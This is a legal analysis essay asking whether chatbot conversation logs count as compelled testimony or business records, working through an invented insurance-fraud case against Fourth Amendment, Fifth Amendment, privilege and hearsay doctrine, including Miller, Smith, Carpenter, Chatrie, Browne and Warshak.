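# Are chatbot conversation logs compelled testimony or ordinary business records?

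## What a chat log is and which rules decide who may read it

A chat log is the stored record of a conversation with a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. It contains the user's prompts, the model's outputs, timestamps and account data. The company that runs the chatbot (the provider) usually keeps the log on its own servers. Many people use chatbots for reflective conversation, in which they work out their thoughts, feelings or plans. A log of such a conversation reads much like a diary, but a company holds it. Police, prosecutors and opponents in lawsuits have started asking for these logs.

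American lawyers can draw on two old categories, testimony and business records. Testimony is what a person discloses from their own mind, and the Constitution limits how far the government can compel it from someone who might face prosecution. A business record is something an organisation makes and keeps in the ordinary course of its work, and an investigator can often get one with a written demand that no judge has reviewed. A chat log has features of both. German constitutional law starts instead from a core area of private life that the state may not enter.

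In an invented case, a pipe has burst in Ruth's flat. Late on a Tuesday she tells ChatGPT that she has just had a shouting match with her brother over the $9,000 she owes him, and that the insurer's claim form has a box for electronics. Her laptop died a month before the leak. "I could just put it down," she types. ChatGPT replies that claiming for it would be insurance fraud, and asks about the quarrel. She writes about money and her brother for most of an hour, then says she won't claim for the laptop. On Thursday she returns and types that she has claimed for it.

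### What the provider has, and four ways to get it

OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists the data the company collects. Ruth's prompts count as "Content", as do any photographs of the wet floor she uploaded. The company also collects her name, date of birth, payment details, IP address, browser, device type and rough location, and the date and time of each request. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that its responses to warrants include text or files "input or output", which covers the model's replies as well as Ruth's prompts.

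The main copy is on OpenAI's servers, but Ruth can read, export and delete it. Her settings and OpenAI's legal duties affect how long OpenAI keeps a deleted chat. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* describes the export as a ZIP file that holds the account's conversations, with a viewer for searching them. Anyone holding her unlocked phone can open the same history in the app. If she had used an account that her employer managed, its administrators could read the conversation too.

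Police can get the log from her phone. *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes a vandalism case in which, according to the police, the suspect gave them his passcode and agreed to a search. They found conversations in which he had asked ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windshields.

Police can also request logs from the provider. OpenAI (2026) tells government agencies that it discloses content only under a valid warrant, which a judge issues on a showing of probable cause, or its equivalent. For other account data it accepts a subpoena, which usually requires only that the data be relevant. It makes an exception for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury, and it generally notifies the user before disclosure unless the law forbids it. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, has a vaguer policy, which Stanford CIS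 (2026) quotes as requiring "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant". The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal statute, sets rules on when providers may or must disclose what they store.

Requests of this kind are still few, but their number is growing fast. OpenAI received 13 government requests for content and 57 for other account data in the second half of 2024. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 and 620 for the first half of 2026. Anthropic reported two content requests for the second half of 2025.

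A civil opponent can demand the log from Ruth herself. If she sues the insurer for refusing to pay, its lawyers can ask for her chats about the claim. Her brother can do the same if he sues for his $9,000, and the Tuesday conversation is the useful one for him because she admits the debt in it. A demand for documents in a lawsuit covers whatever the other side controls, and Ruth controls her whole chat history because she can export it.

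Finally, a civil opponent can ask the provider for the logs. OpenAI (2026) accepts civil subpoenas that come from, or through, a California court. If the requester wants data about the person on the other side of the lawsuit, OpenAI may object until the requester has exhausted attempts to get it from that person. Sometimes the provider is the opponent. In the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered the company in May 2025 to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users who were not parties to the suit had asked it to delete, as VentureBeat reported in *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* (2025).

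### Which rules apply to which route

The Fourth Amendment restricts searches and seizures by the government. Officers conduct a search if they physically intrude on a protected area to get information, or if they violate an expectation of privacy that the person actually holds and society recognises as reasonable. A search ordinarily requires a warrant. The amendment therefore covers officers who go through Ruth's phone, but not her brother or the insurer, who are private parties.

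It is less clear whether the Fourth Amendment protects chat logs that officers get from OpenAI, because under the third-party doctrine a person has no Fourth Amendment protection in information voluntarily handed to someone else. In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service knew of no federal decision on whether that doctrine removes protection from chat histories. The next month the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) that police conduct a search when they obtain a person's phone location data, even though a technology company holds it. The ruling did not address chat histories.

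The Fifth Amendment stops the government from forcing people to be witnesses against themselves. It applies only where a statement is compelled, testimonial and incriminating. An act or statement is testimonial if it discloses the contents of a person's mind. It can be incriminating without being a confession. Under the usual formula, quoted in a Federalist Society article on *Hiibel v. Sixth Judicial District Court* (2004), it is enough to "furnish a link in the chain of evidence needed to prosecute". In that case, Larry Hiibel argued before the Supreme Court that his conviction for withholding his name violated the amendment. He lost because giving his name posed no reasonable danger of incriminating him.

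Ruth's words are testimonial, and on Thursday they are plainly incriminating, but the Fifth Amendment gives her no objection when police serve a warrant on OpenAI. She typed the words voluntarily, and the warrant does not require her to do anything. The Amendment can protect her if she has to act, for instance by unlocking the phone or producing the export, because under the act-of-production doctrine handing over a document can itself be testimony that the document exists and belongs to her. She can raise the same objection against the insurer, since a civil litigant may also refuse to give answers that could lead to prosecution.

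Privilege protects certain confidential communications, and it can block all four routes. The established privileges depend on a relationship, such as client and lawyer or patient and psychotherapist, and Ruth confided in neither a lawyer nor a therapist. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called for a new privilege for conversations with AI. Without one, Ruth would have to connect her chats to an existing relationship, for instance by showing that she wrote them as notes for her lawyer.

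Civil discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which the parties collect evidence, governs the demands from the insurer and the brother. In federal court, a party may request anything that is relevant to a claim or defence, proportionate to the needs of the case and not privileged. No judge has to approve the request first. These rules protect Ruth's private reflections no more than her plumber's invoice, unless she persuades a judge to limit the request or restrict who may see the answer.

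### Two meanings of "business record"

Lawyers use the phrase "business record" in two different arguments, and each has its own test.

In the argument about privacy, a business record is the company's own record of its dealings with a customer. The classic example is a bank's record of an account, in which the Supreme Court found in 1976 that the customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy. In a 2013 case about phone location data, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, defined business records as "records of transactions to which the record-keeper is a party". It contrasted them with the contents of letters, calls and emails, which a business carries from one person to another.

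Ruth's conversation is hard to place on either side of that boundary. She wrote only to OpenAI's system, which answered her, so the company looks like a party to the exchange, as a bank is to a deposit. But her message looks far more like a letter than a deposit slip. OpenAI treats it like a letter, since its policy is to require a warrant for it. A court could decide otherwise, and the comparison with the bank is the best argument for doing so.

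The other argument is about what a jury may hear. The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025) defines hearsay as a statement made outside the current trial or hearing that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts exclude hearsay unless an exception applies, and Rule 803(6) is the exception for business records. Someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time of the events it describes. The business must have kept the record in the course of a regular activity and must make such records as a regular practice. A custodian or other qualified witness must confirm all this, in person or by certificate. The other side can still get the record excluded by showing that its source or preparation makes it untrustworthy. Teaching notes from Indiana University warn students that a document does not qualify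 merely because it is the record of a business.

So a judge's ruling on whether police needed a warrant for Ruth's log does not settle whether all or part of the log can be admitted at trial.

### The log in front of a jury

Suppose federal prosecutors charge Ruth with wire fraud, since she filed her claim online. They have the log from OpenAI and a certificate from its records custodian. Rule 803(6) seems at first to fit, because Ruth knew what she was doing and typed it at the time, and OpenAI routinely stores such conversations.

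In the Third Circuit's *USA v. Tony Browne* (2016), prosecutors similarly argued that Facebook chats were business records. Browne had used Facebook to extort sexual images from minors. Facebook's custodian certified that the company's automated systems had made and kept the chats in the course of regular activity. The appeals court held that the chats as a whole were not business records. The business records exception exists because businesses check and rely on what they write down, and Facebook did neither with its users' messages. At most, its custodian could confirm that certain accounts had exchanged messages on certain dates and times. The judges compared this to a postal receipt, which doesn't show that the letter is accurate.

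A chatbot provider makes more use of what people type than Facebook did, because its system has to process each prompt to answer it. But OpenAI never checks whether Ruth's laptop was broken, and business records are trusted because the business checks them. Courts disagree about certificates, and the Fourth Circuit accepted one for Facebook pages two years before *Browne*. The disagreement would hardly help Ruth, because her own words can be admitted more easily another way.

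Under Rule 801(d)(2), a party's own statement is not hearsay when the opposing side offers it. The statement need not be reliable or part of any routine, and the party need not have meant anyone to read it. The Third Circuit upheld the use of four of the five Facebook chats on this ground, because Browne had taken part in them. The fifth was a conversation between two of his victims about him. The court ruled that it was inadmissible hearsay, but that admitting it was a harmless error given the other evidence. If Ruth's brother had told his own chatbot that she was cheating her insurer, prosecutors would face the same hearsay problem in using his log against her.

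They do have to show that Ruth was the one typing, and OpenAI's certificate can't establish that. Other evidence proved this in *Browne*. Browne admitted that the account was his, victims who had arranged meetings through it identified him in court, and details in the messages, including his work as a plumber, matched his life. In Ruth's case, the brother could testify about the shouting match and the $9,000, and the IP address might lead to her flat.

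The model's replies are admitted mostly as context. The Third Circuit allowed the victims' messages to Browne for that purpose, since the jury could not have understood his messages without them, and the same reasoning fits a chatbot's replies. The rules also define a statement as a *person's* assertion, so a model's output arguably cannot be hearsay. The replies can still help the prosecution, which must prove that Ruth meant to deceive. The Tuesday reply is good evidence that she had read a warning. If the model had written on Thursday "so you claimed for a laptop that was already broken" and she had typed "yes", prosecutors could argue that she had adopted the sentence as her own.

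Ruth's lawyer will want the jury to see that on Tuesday she decided against it. Rule 801(d)(2) doesn't help the defence, because it covers only statements that the opposing side offers. Two other rules may help. One lets a party insist on the rest of a statement where fairness requires it, and the other, Rule 803(3), admits a person's statement of present intention or feeling. Rule 803(3) excludes statements of memory offered to prove the thing remembered, which matters for reflective conversations. "I'm not going to do it" could be admitted under this rule, but "The laptop was still working on Sunday" could not be admitted under it to prove that the laptop was working.

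The log therefore has the form of a business record, with the times and account numbers that OpenAI's systems generate, but its content is a confession. This hearsay analysis concerns the trial. Under Rule 1101, the hearsay rules do not apply to grand juries, applications for search warrants or sentencing, whereas privilege applies at every stage. The police and prosecutors have already read the whole conversation by the time anyone argues about hearsay.

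### Three questions

There is little law specific to chat logs, so courts rely on older cases about bank records, emails, diaries and passwords. Three questions help determine whether an older case fits.

Ruth has almost no Fifth Amendment claim if the demand compels OpenAI to produce the chat log, whatever she wrote in it, but she has at least an argument if she has to produce the log herself.

If Ruth kept a paper diary in a drawer, only she would have it, and the police would have to come to her for it. They can get a chat log from either her phone or the provider, and the third-party doctrine becomes an issue only if they go to the provider.

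Some parts of Ruth's log reveal more of her thinking than others. Her login time reveals very little, and a question about her deductible, had she asked one, would have revealed a little more. The hour of conversation about her brother and the lie is close to a transcript of someone making up her mind. OpenAI's policy separates the login time, which a subpoena can reach, from everything she typed, but it does not distinguish a question about a deductible from that hour of conversation.

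## Bank, phone and location records: from Miller to Chatrie

If police go to OpenAI for Ruth's log, the third-party doctrine is the main obstacle to any Fourth Amendment claim she might make. The doctrine comes from two 1970s decisions, one about a bank and one about a telephone company. Since 2018 the Supreme Court has twice refused to apply it to phone location records. In the second of those cases, *Chatrie*, five justices compared the records to a personal journal. In all four cases the police went to a company and the suspect never had to hand anything over, so the Fifth Amendment played no part.

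### Miller's cheques and Smith's phone call

The Supreme Court case *United States v. Miller* (1976) arose from a fire in January 1973 at a warehouse that Mitch Miller rented in Georgia. Firemen and sheriff's officials found a 7,500-gallon distillery and 175 gallons of untaxed whiskey inside. Two weeks later, federal agents took grand jury subpoenas to his two banks. A court clerk had issued the subpoenas blank, and the prosecutor's office had filled them in. Without telling Miller, the banks let the agents see his accounts on microfilm and gave them copies of cheques, deposit slips and statements. At trial, prosecutors used the cheques as evidence that he had rented a truck and bought radio equipment, sheet metal and pipe.

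Miller argued that the records were copies of his own papers, which he had shared with the banks for a limited purpose. He lost 7–2. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that Miller neither owned nor possessed the documents. They were "the business records of the banks", and the banks had been parties to the transactions in them. Powell also found nothing confidential in the contents of a cheque, which people write for use in commerce. He concluded that a depositor "takes the risk, in revealing his affairs to another" that the other will pass the information to the government, even if the depositor assumed that the bank would use it for only one purpose and keep it in confidence.

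That last point weakens the position of anyone who relies on a privacy policy. But Powell thought the Court also had to examine what kind of documents the agents had obtained, not just the act of handing over information. In a footnote, he observed that these subpoenas were narrow and did not amount to a wide-ranging inquiry into "intimate areas of an individual's personal affairs".

The Supreme Court's *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) extended the doctrine from information given to bank employees to information given to machines. In March 1976 a man robbed Patricia McDonough in Baltimore and then made threatening calls to her. During one call he told her to step out onto her porch, and she saw the car from the robbery moving slowly past. Police traced the car to Michael Lee Smith. Without a warrant or court order, they asked the phone company to install a pen register, a device that records the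 numbers a customer dials. It recorded a call from Smith's home to McDonough's the same day.

Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for five of the eight justices who took part, held that using the pen register was not a search. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the Court had ruled that agents needed a warrant to attach a listening device to the outside of a phone booth. Blackmun distinguished that case on the ground that the pen register picked up no words. He added that callers know they must give the company a number to be connected, and that they see their long-distance calls listed on the bill.

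Smith replied that no human being had received his number. He argued that automatic equipment, unlike an operator, retains only what the company programs it to record, and that phone companies usually kept no record of local calls. Blackmun rejected this, writing that the equipment was "merely the modern counterpart of the operator" and that it made no constitutional difference whether the company chose to keep a record. Ruth's lawyer therefore can't get far by arguing that she confided only in a machine. The difference between a number and a conversation gives the lawyer a stronger argument, because most of her log is conversation.

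Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented. He wrote that people who give facts to a bank or phone company for a limited purpose need not expect those facts to go to other people for other purposes. He also argued that nobody can meaningfully assume a risk without a realistic alternative, and a person who needs a telephone has none. Finally, he warned that if privacy depends on what people expect, the government could end the privacy of the mail by announcing that it would read a random sample of letters.

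### What Carpenter changed

A majority of the Supreme Court accepted Marshall's point about choice almost forty years later, in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). While the FBI was investigating robberies of Radio Shack and T-Mobile stores in Michigan and Ohio, prosecutors obtained court orders for the cell-site records of one suspect, Timothy Carpenter. Each time a phone connects to an antenna, the carrier logs the time and the antenna, which gives a rough position. The Stored Communications Act required prosecutors to show only reasonable grounds to believe that the records were relevant and material to the investigation, a lower standard than probable cause. The carriers handed over 12,898 location points, most of them from a 127-day period, and an FBI agent used them to make maps that put Carpenter's phone near four of the robberies. The trial court sentenced him to more than 100 years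 in prison.

The government argued that these were business records, like Miller's cheques. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for five justices, accepted that carriers collect the data for commercial reasons, such as finding weak spots in their networks, but held that obtaining it was a search and that the FBI should have got a warrant. He reasoned that *Miller* and *Smith* did not control the case because cell-site data differed from cheques and dialled numbers in two ways.

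Phone location records reveal far more than bank or call records because a phone goes with its owner into homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters. A log of its movements discloses family, political, religious and sexual ties. Police can also use it to trace anyone's past movements without having picked a suspect in advance, going back as far as the carriers keep records, which at that time was up to five years.

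Roberts also wrote that location information is not "truly 'shared' as one normally understands the term", because hardly anyone can take part in modern life without a phone, and a phone generates location records whenever it is on, whatever its owner does.

Roberts called the decision narrow. He left *Miller* and *Smith* in force, held only that obtaining seven days of cell-site data was a search, and did not decide whether obtaining data for a shorter period would be one. Justice Anthony Kennedy, in dissent, thought the new line made no sense, since the government could still collect without a warrant every credit card purchase a person made over months or years.

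One exchange with the dissenters is more relevant to chat logs than to location records. Justice Samuel Alito argued that a subpoena for documents is subject to a lenient standard whatever the suspect's expectation of privacy. Roberts replied that, on that view, the police could collect private letters or the contents of a phone by subpoena. Kennedy did not go as far as Alito. He left open whether officers need a warrant for the "modern-day equivalents of an individual's own 'papers' or 'effects'" when a third party holds them, and cited *Warshak*, an appeals court decision about email. Roberts called this a sensible exception and said that, if it applies, such documents should receive full Fourth Amendment protection. His remark did not decide anything about papers, but it is the best sentence in *Carpenter* for someone in Ruth's position, because it concerns what people write and doesn't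 require the record to give a detailed picture of someone's life.

### Nineteen phones, then nine, then three

On 20 May 2019 a man at a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, handed a teller a note demanding $100,000. He then drew a gun and left on foot with $195,000. Police learned little from witnesses and camera footage except that he had seemed to be talking on a phone. In June they obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to produce data on the phones inside a boundary on a map, and served it on Google. Hundreds of millions of people had turned on Google's Location History service, which logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within roughly 20 metres.

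The boundary was a circle around the credit union with a radius of 150 metres, and the process had three steps:

1. Google supplied location data, without names, for the 19 users whose phones had been inside the circle between 4:20 and 5:20 p.m.
2. The officers chose nine of the 19. Google supplied their movements from 3:50 to 5:50 p.m., outside the circle as well as inside it, still without names.
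3. The officers chose three of the nine, and Google identified them.

One of the three was Okello Chatrie, who had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area immediately after leaving.

The warrant set almost no criteria for choosing users in either of the two rounds. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson noted in a concurring opinion that the officers first asked for further data and account details on all 19 users and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. Even among the nine users, the data showed three people travelling to or from homes, a school and a hospital.

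The trial judge found the warrant unconstitutional but admitted the evidence because the officers had relied on the warrant in good faith. A panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, held that no search had taken place. The full court then split 7–7 on that point. At the Supreme Court, Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five justices that obtaining the data was a search. Justice Neil Gorsuch cast the sixth vote on different grounds.

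### Why two hours were enough

The government's main argument was that two hours of movements reveal little. It suggested that a single visit to a doctor's office doesn't show why the person went. Kagan answered that many single trips are private, and gave examples from an earlier opinion, including trips to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic and a criminal defence lawyer.

She also objected to deciding whether police conducted a search by how much information they obtained. An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only the hall rug has still searched the house, and the search in *Katz* captured only 18 minutes of talk. Officers also don't know beforehand what they will find, so the results can't determine whether they conducted a search. The government had conceded that tracking someone into a private home for two hours would "probably" be a search. Kagan thought this concession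 defeated the government's argument, because the method is the same wherever the person goes.

Kagan's most important point for other kinds of record is that Google held the whole database, so the police could choose, with hindsight, the two hours that interested them. She called a short time limit on such a request "more a practical benefit to the government than a limit". She also doubted that a grace period could work. If it lasted six hours, could an officer ask for the data from 6 a.m. to noon and then for another six hours from 12:30?

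All of this applies easily to chatbots. Ruth's Tuesday conversation lasted less than an hour, and an investigator who knows the date of her claim can request only that week's logs. If chat logs have Fourth Amendment protection, the government will have trouble arguing that one evening's logs are too little to be protected.

### Why opting in was not a waiver

The government also argued that Chatrie had volunteered his data. A phone produces cell-site records automatically, but a user has to turn Location History on, and only about a third of Google's account holders had done so. In the government's view, Chatrie had chosen to expose his movements, as Miller had exposed his finances.

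Kagan began with how Google obtained that choice. It prompted people when they opened an account, set up an Android phone or installed certain apps, and it told Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without the service. Google did not tell them in the prompt how often or how precisely it would record their location, or that the police might get the results.

She then argued more broadly that almost everything people do on a smartphone involves some kind of opting in. Someone who sends an email through Gmail, uploads a picture to Google Photos or adds an entry to Google Calendar puts private material on a company's servers, and no one has to do any of these things to own a phone. If opting in were enough to lose protection, people would lose it for all of them. She also did not want judges to count subscribers. The government had said at argument that the case would be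 "much closer" if 80 percent of active account holders had enabled the service. Kagan asked what should happen when a popular feature falls out of fashion, or when everyone in one age group uses it and nobody else does. She concluded that people do not share private information in the relevant sense "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

Gorsuch asked whether his colleagues meant to give the third-party doctrine "a quiet burial" for everything that people share through smartphone apps. Kagan's formal holding covers only location information, but nothing in her reasoning obviously limits it to location, and by 2026 talking to a chatbot is an ordinary use of a phone. Ruth's laptop was broken, so we can suppose she typed on her phone. It would be odd if that gave her more privacy than someone who typed the same words on a laptop, but the opinion focuses on phones, and a judge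 who wanted to read it narrowly could begin by limiting it to them.

### The personal journal

Kagan found another difference between Location History and cell-site records, which made her case stronger than the one in *Carpenter*. Most people have never heard of cell-site records and would never ask to see them, but Google's users consult their Location History and can edit it. They use it to find a restaurant they liked two weeks earlier or to check when they last visited a friend. The records "serve as a personal journal of a user's movements". They resemble emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which a user "reasonably views as his own" although Google stores them. He therefore also reasonably expects the government to keep out.

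This passage matters because Kagan took for granted that emails and documents held by a company are protected. In 2018 Kennedy had still treated the protection of personal papers in a company's hands as an open question. Eight years later a majority treated emails and documents as the clear case and used them to argue for protecting location data. Kagan also knew that Google used the location data to improve its apps, and did not think this made the journal any less the user's. Still, she was explaining why a log of movements deserves protection. She did not need to decide what protection a written document gets, so a lower court could treat the comparison as an aside.

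### Gorsuch: a diary in someone else's keeping

Gorsuch would drop the test of whether people reasonably expect privacy. He thinks it has no basis in the Constitution's text and leaves judges to enforce their own preferences. He also doubts that most Americans regard the records at their bank, pharmacy or doctor's office as open to the government. The Fourth Amendment protects "persons, houses, papers, and effects", so he would ask whether the data was one of those things and whether the government searched it.

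Gorsuch concluded that the location data was one of Chatrie's effects, a word that in the eighteenth century covered almost any personal property. Google's agreement with Chatrie called the data "your" information. Chatrie could review, edit, export and delete it, and Google promised to protect it from unauthorised access. Virginia law describes computer data as property, and the laws of many other states appear to do the same. In Gorsuch's view, Chatrie had left an "electronic diary or map of his travels" with Google for certain purposes and still owned it, just as a driver who hands his keys to a valet still owns the car. The government therefore searched Chatrie's property when it compelled Google to rummage through the diary.

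This approach fits a chat log with less adjustment than Kagan's because it does not depend on location, phones or how many people use the service. Ruth can read, export and delete her history, as Chatrie could. But her claim would depend on OpenAI's terms and her state's law, so two people who typed the same confession could have different rights. Someone who used an employer's account would have a weaker claim to own the log. Gorsuch also wrote only for himself, although he pointed out that Kagan's phrase about what a user understands "as his own" comes close to describing property.

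### The dissents

Alito first objected that the Court should not have taken the case, because Chatrie was almost certain to lose anyway since the officers had acted in good faith. He added that Google had since moved Location History onto users' devices and could no longer answer such warrants. On the merits, he applied *Miller* directly. Chatrie gave Google his location, and Google made a record of it. Like Miller's banks, Google was not a neutral custodian, since it used the data for purposes such as targeted advertising. Google also told users that it might share the data with law enforcement.

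His best argument is about consistency. Bank and card records show which churches and parties people give money to and whether they see a psychiatrist, and paying by card is about as hard to avoid as carrying a phone. If police can have those records without a warrant, the majority needs a reason why they can't have two hours of locations, and Kagan offered little beyond *Carpenter*'s statement that the two are qualitatively different. But a reader troubled by the inconsistency may conclude instead that *Miller* was wrongly decided.

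In a passage that no other justice joined, Alito distinguished a file from the facts in it. Google had given the police a spreadsheet compiled from its Location History files, not the files themselves, and Alito reasoned that nobody owns the historical fact of where he was at five o'clock. If Chatrie had written a private memoir about his crimes, Alito argued, he would have no Fourth Amendment claim when the police asked a proofreader whether Chatrie had been at the credit union during the robbery.

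Police who obtain a chat log are like police who obtain the memoir, because they can read the whole text in the writer's own words, including the parts about her brother. The equivalent of the proofreader example would be asking OpenAI to check whether a certain user mentioned a laptop on Thursday and answer yes or no. Under Alito's distinction, Ruth might have a property claim against the demand for the log but not against the yes-or-no question, even though the answer would do her nearly as much damage. He would probably reject a claim against either demand, since he also maintains that American law did not treat an order to produce documents as a search until the late nineteenth century.

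Alito, again without support from the others, asked whether the police now need a warrant for other records, such as someone's Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payments. He placed all of these squarely within the third-party doctrine and said that a holding about location did not, on its face, change that. He also predicted that the limitation to location would soon fade.

Michael Price, who represented Chatrie, told CyberScoop that the government can no longer avoid the Fourth Amendment by calling location history "and other cell phone data" third-party records. His claim goes further than the Court's decision. Pennsylvania's highest court, however, held in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025) that users generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches, as Fallon, a business litigation lawyer, points out in a July 2026 commentary. But *Kurtz* came before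 *Chatrie*, and courts now have to reconcile its reasoning about voluntary disclosure with Kagan's.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote a separate one-paragraph dissent. She accepts *Carpenter* and did not object to hearing the case. She joined Alito's application of the older precedents but not his historical argument or his attack on the majority's new rule. She reasoned that Chatrie could not reasonably expect his movements to stay private because he had made them in public and had chosen to disclose them to Google. Her point about public movements doesn't apply to Ruth, who did nothing in public, but her point about disclosure fits Ruth better than Chatrie because Ruth chose every word she sent.

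### Ruth's log under the same tests

A chat log can reveal more than a location record. The government could argue that a stop at a doctor's office doesn't show the reason for the visit, but Ruth typed out her reasons. In *Smith*, Blackmun also distinguished protected conversations from dialled numbers, and her words fall in the first category.

In another way, a chatbot log reveals less than phone location records. A phone tracks its owner all day, but a chatbot provider has only what the user decides to type, and many people's logs are mostly recipes and spreadsheet formulas. *Carpenter*'s language about "near perfect surveillance" does not describe such logs. Under Kagan's view that a search doesn't depend on what it finds, judges would not have to separate mundane logs from sensitive ones. But that view helps only after a court has accepted that chat logs are the sort of record the Fourth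 Amendment protects.

The comparison with *Chatrie* is weakest on whether the user shared the data. Kagan reasoned that Chatrie had not shared his data in the normal sense of wanting a third party to see or use it. Location History ran in the background whether or not he was using his phone. Ruth, however, wrote to a system that processes what it receives, and she wanted an answer. A prosecutor could describe this in Powell's words, as revealing her affairs to another, and could add from *Smith* that disclosing information to a company's machine counts as disclosing it to the company.

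Ruth's lawyer can reply that she wanted a response from the model, and nothing suggests that she wanted anyone at OpenAI to know about her brother. Powell had stressed that bank employees saw Miller's records in the ordinary course of business. The risk he described also comes from cases in which someone confided in a person who then chose to help the police, whereas OpenAI's stated policy is to refuse requests for content without a warrant, so the police would be compelling it. A caller in a phone booth takes the chance that the listener will repeat what he hears, but under *Katz* the police still need a warrant to listen in. In *Katz*, however, the phone company carried words between two people, and here OpenAI's own system receives the words and answers them. None of the location cases settles whether that difference matters.

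Ruth has a good argument that the record is her own. She reopened her chat history on Thursday and continued the conversation, much as people go back to a diary. The model wrote part of the text, but Google also created material from Chatrie's raw data, including a timeline of his travels, and Kagan mentioned this without treating it as a problem.

The provider's own use of the record matters less than it once did. Powell counted the banks' stake in the transactions against Miller. But the Court later protected customers even though carriers used cell-site data to run their networks and sold it in aggregated form, and even though Google used Location History for its apps and advertising. If OpenAI trains models on Ruth's messages as well as answering them, it has a longer-lasting interest in the text, but that alone would not defeat her claim under the majority's reasoning. It probably would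 under Alito's reasoning.

A judge who follows Kagan's opinion closely should therefore require a warrant for the conversation, though this would modestly extend the decision. Relying on Roberts's remark about personal papers is a safer way to reach the same result, because it avoids any argument about whether a chat resembles a map.

Ruth's IP address and rough location are the part of OpenAI's log closest to *Chatrie*'s holding, though they reveal the least. OpenAI discloses data other than content in response to a subpoena. Kagan wrote that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in records about their phone's location, and Location History drew partly on IP addresses. But an IP address alone usually gives a much less precise location than Google could, and Roberts had expressly set aside business records that reveal location only incidentally. So it is uncertain whether a subpoena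 is still enough to obtain Ruth's IP address and location.

### What went back to the Fourth Circuit

A ruling that something is a search means only that it must be reasonable, which usually requires a valid warrant. The police in *Chatrie* had a warrant, and the Supreme Court sent the case back for the Fourth Circuit to decide whether it was good enough (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026, *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*). For each of the three steps, the appeals court must decide whether the officers had probable cause and whether the warrant described the search specifically enough. Chatrie, the defendant, compares the first step to the general warrants of the colonial period, since it swept in everyone near the credit union, and says that the other two left too much to the police. Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would already have ruled that the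 second and third steps failed, because no judge had approved the officers' choices.

The Fourth Circuit may also reconsider the good-faith exception. Alito put Chatrie's chances of excluding the evidence at "virtually zero". That evidence may include a gun matching the one used in the robbery, nearly $100,000 in bands signed by the teller, and his confession.

A warrant for Ruth's chats would avoid the problem at the first step, because it would name one person's account. If her insurer reported a suspicious claim, investigators might well establish probable cause. They would still face a version of the problem at steps two and three, which is who decides how much of the account they may read. Google could hand over two hours of movements and withhold the rest of the day. But on Tuesday Ruth wrote about the laptop and her brother in the same conversation, often within a few lines of each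 other, so a date limit would not separate them.

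## Emails, search queries and warrants for chatbot accounts

The location cases don't quite fit Ruth's situation, because she wrote to a system that answered her. Lower court cases about emails and search queries are closer. Those courts protect email, which a provider carries to someone else, but disagree about search queries, which people type to the company itself, much as Ruth typed to ChatGPT. Congress wrote rules for stored messages in 1986, and courts have yet to settle whether those rules cover chatbots.

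### The email provider as a post office

The leading email case is *United States v. Warshak* (2010), from the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. Steven Warshak's company sold herbal pills and kept charging customers for refills they had not ordered. Investigators asked his internet provider, NuVox, to keep copies of his future emails. They then demanded the copies with a subpoena and later with a court order, neither of which required probable cause. They collected about 27,000 emails, and Warshak did not find out until more than a year later.

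Judge Danny Boggs compared the email provider NuVox to a post office. Police need a warrant to open a letter at a post office or to make a telephone company record a call. Boggs gave email the same protection because it serves the same purpose as letters and phone calls. He held that the government needs a warrant to compel a provider to hand over the contents of emails, and that the Stored Communications Act is unconstitutional to the extent that it allows the government to get them without one. The court still allowed the emails as evidence because the agents had relied on the statute in good faith.

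Boggs gave two reasons for not applying *Miller*. A bank's files are simple business records, while an email can contain anything. Miller's bank also used his cheques in its own business, while NuVox only passed messages on to the people Warshak had written to. The first reason applies fully to Ruth's log, but the second doesn't apply, because her messages had no recipient beyond the chatbot's provider. A prosecutor arguing that *Warshak* doesn't cover chatbots will start with that difference.

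Her lawyer can answer that plenty of protected writing has no recipient. Nobody receives an unsent draft in Gmail or a diary kept in Google Docs, and the majority in *Chatrie* treated stored documents as the user's own. If a diary in Google Docs is protected, it would be odd for protection to lapse because the software can reply. In *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, written for practising lawyers, Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026) argue that *Warshak* supplies the protection for the content of chat logs and *Chatrie* answers the claim that the user gave up that protection by sharing the content.

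In *Warshak*, Boggs accepted that a provider might defeat its customers' expectation of privacy by announcing that it would audit, inspect and monitor their emails. NuVox had only reserved the right to look at messages to protect its service, and he did not think this mattered much, since a hotel guest keeps his privacy even though the maid has a key. Chatbot companies check conversations for misuse, and many train models on them. In *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence*, Diggs, a lawyer at Winston & Strawn, predicts that police could argue that because of this training, users have no privacy interest in what they type.

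That argument looks weak after *Chatrie*, where Google's own use of the data did not defeat the user's claim. The Second Circuit had ruled similarly in 2024, according to the legal site Lawfare. It held that Google's terms of service, which told users what the company might review, had not ended a defendant's expectation of privacy in his email.

### Two courts on Google searches

Search queries are a closer match for prompts than emails are. In both leading decisions, police had the address of a crime but no suspect, so they asked Google who had searched for that address.

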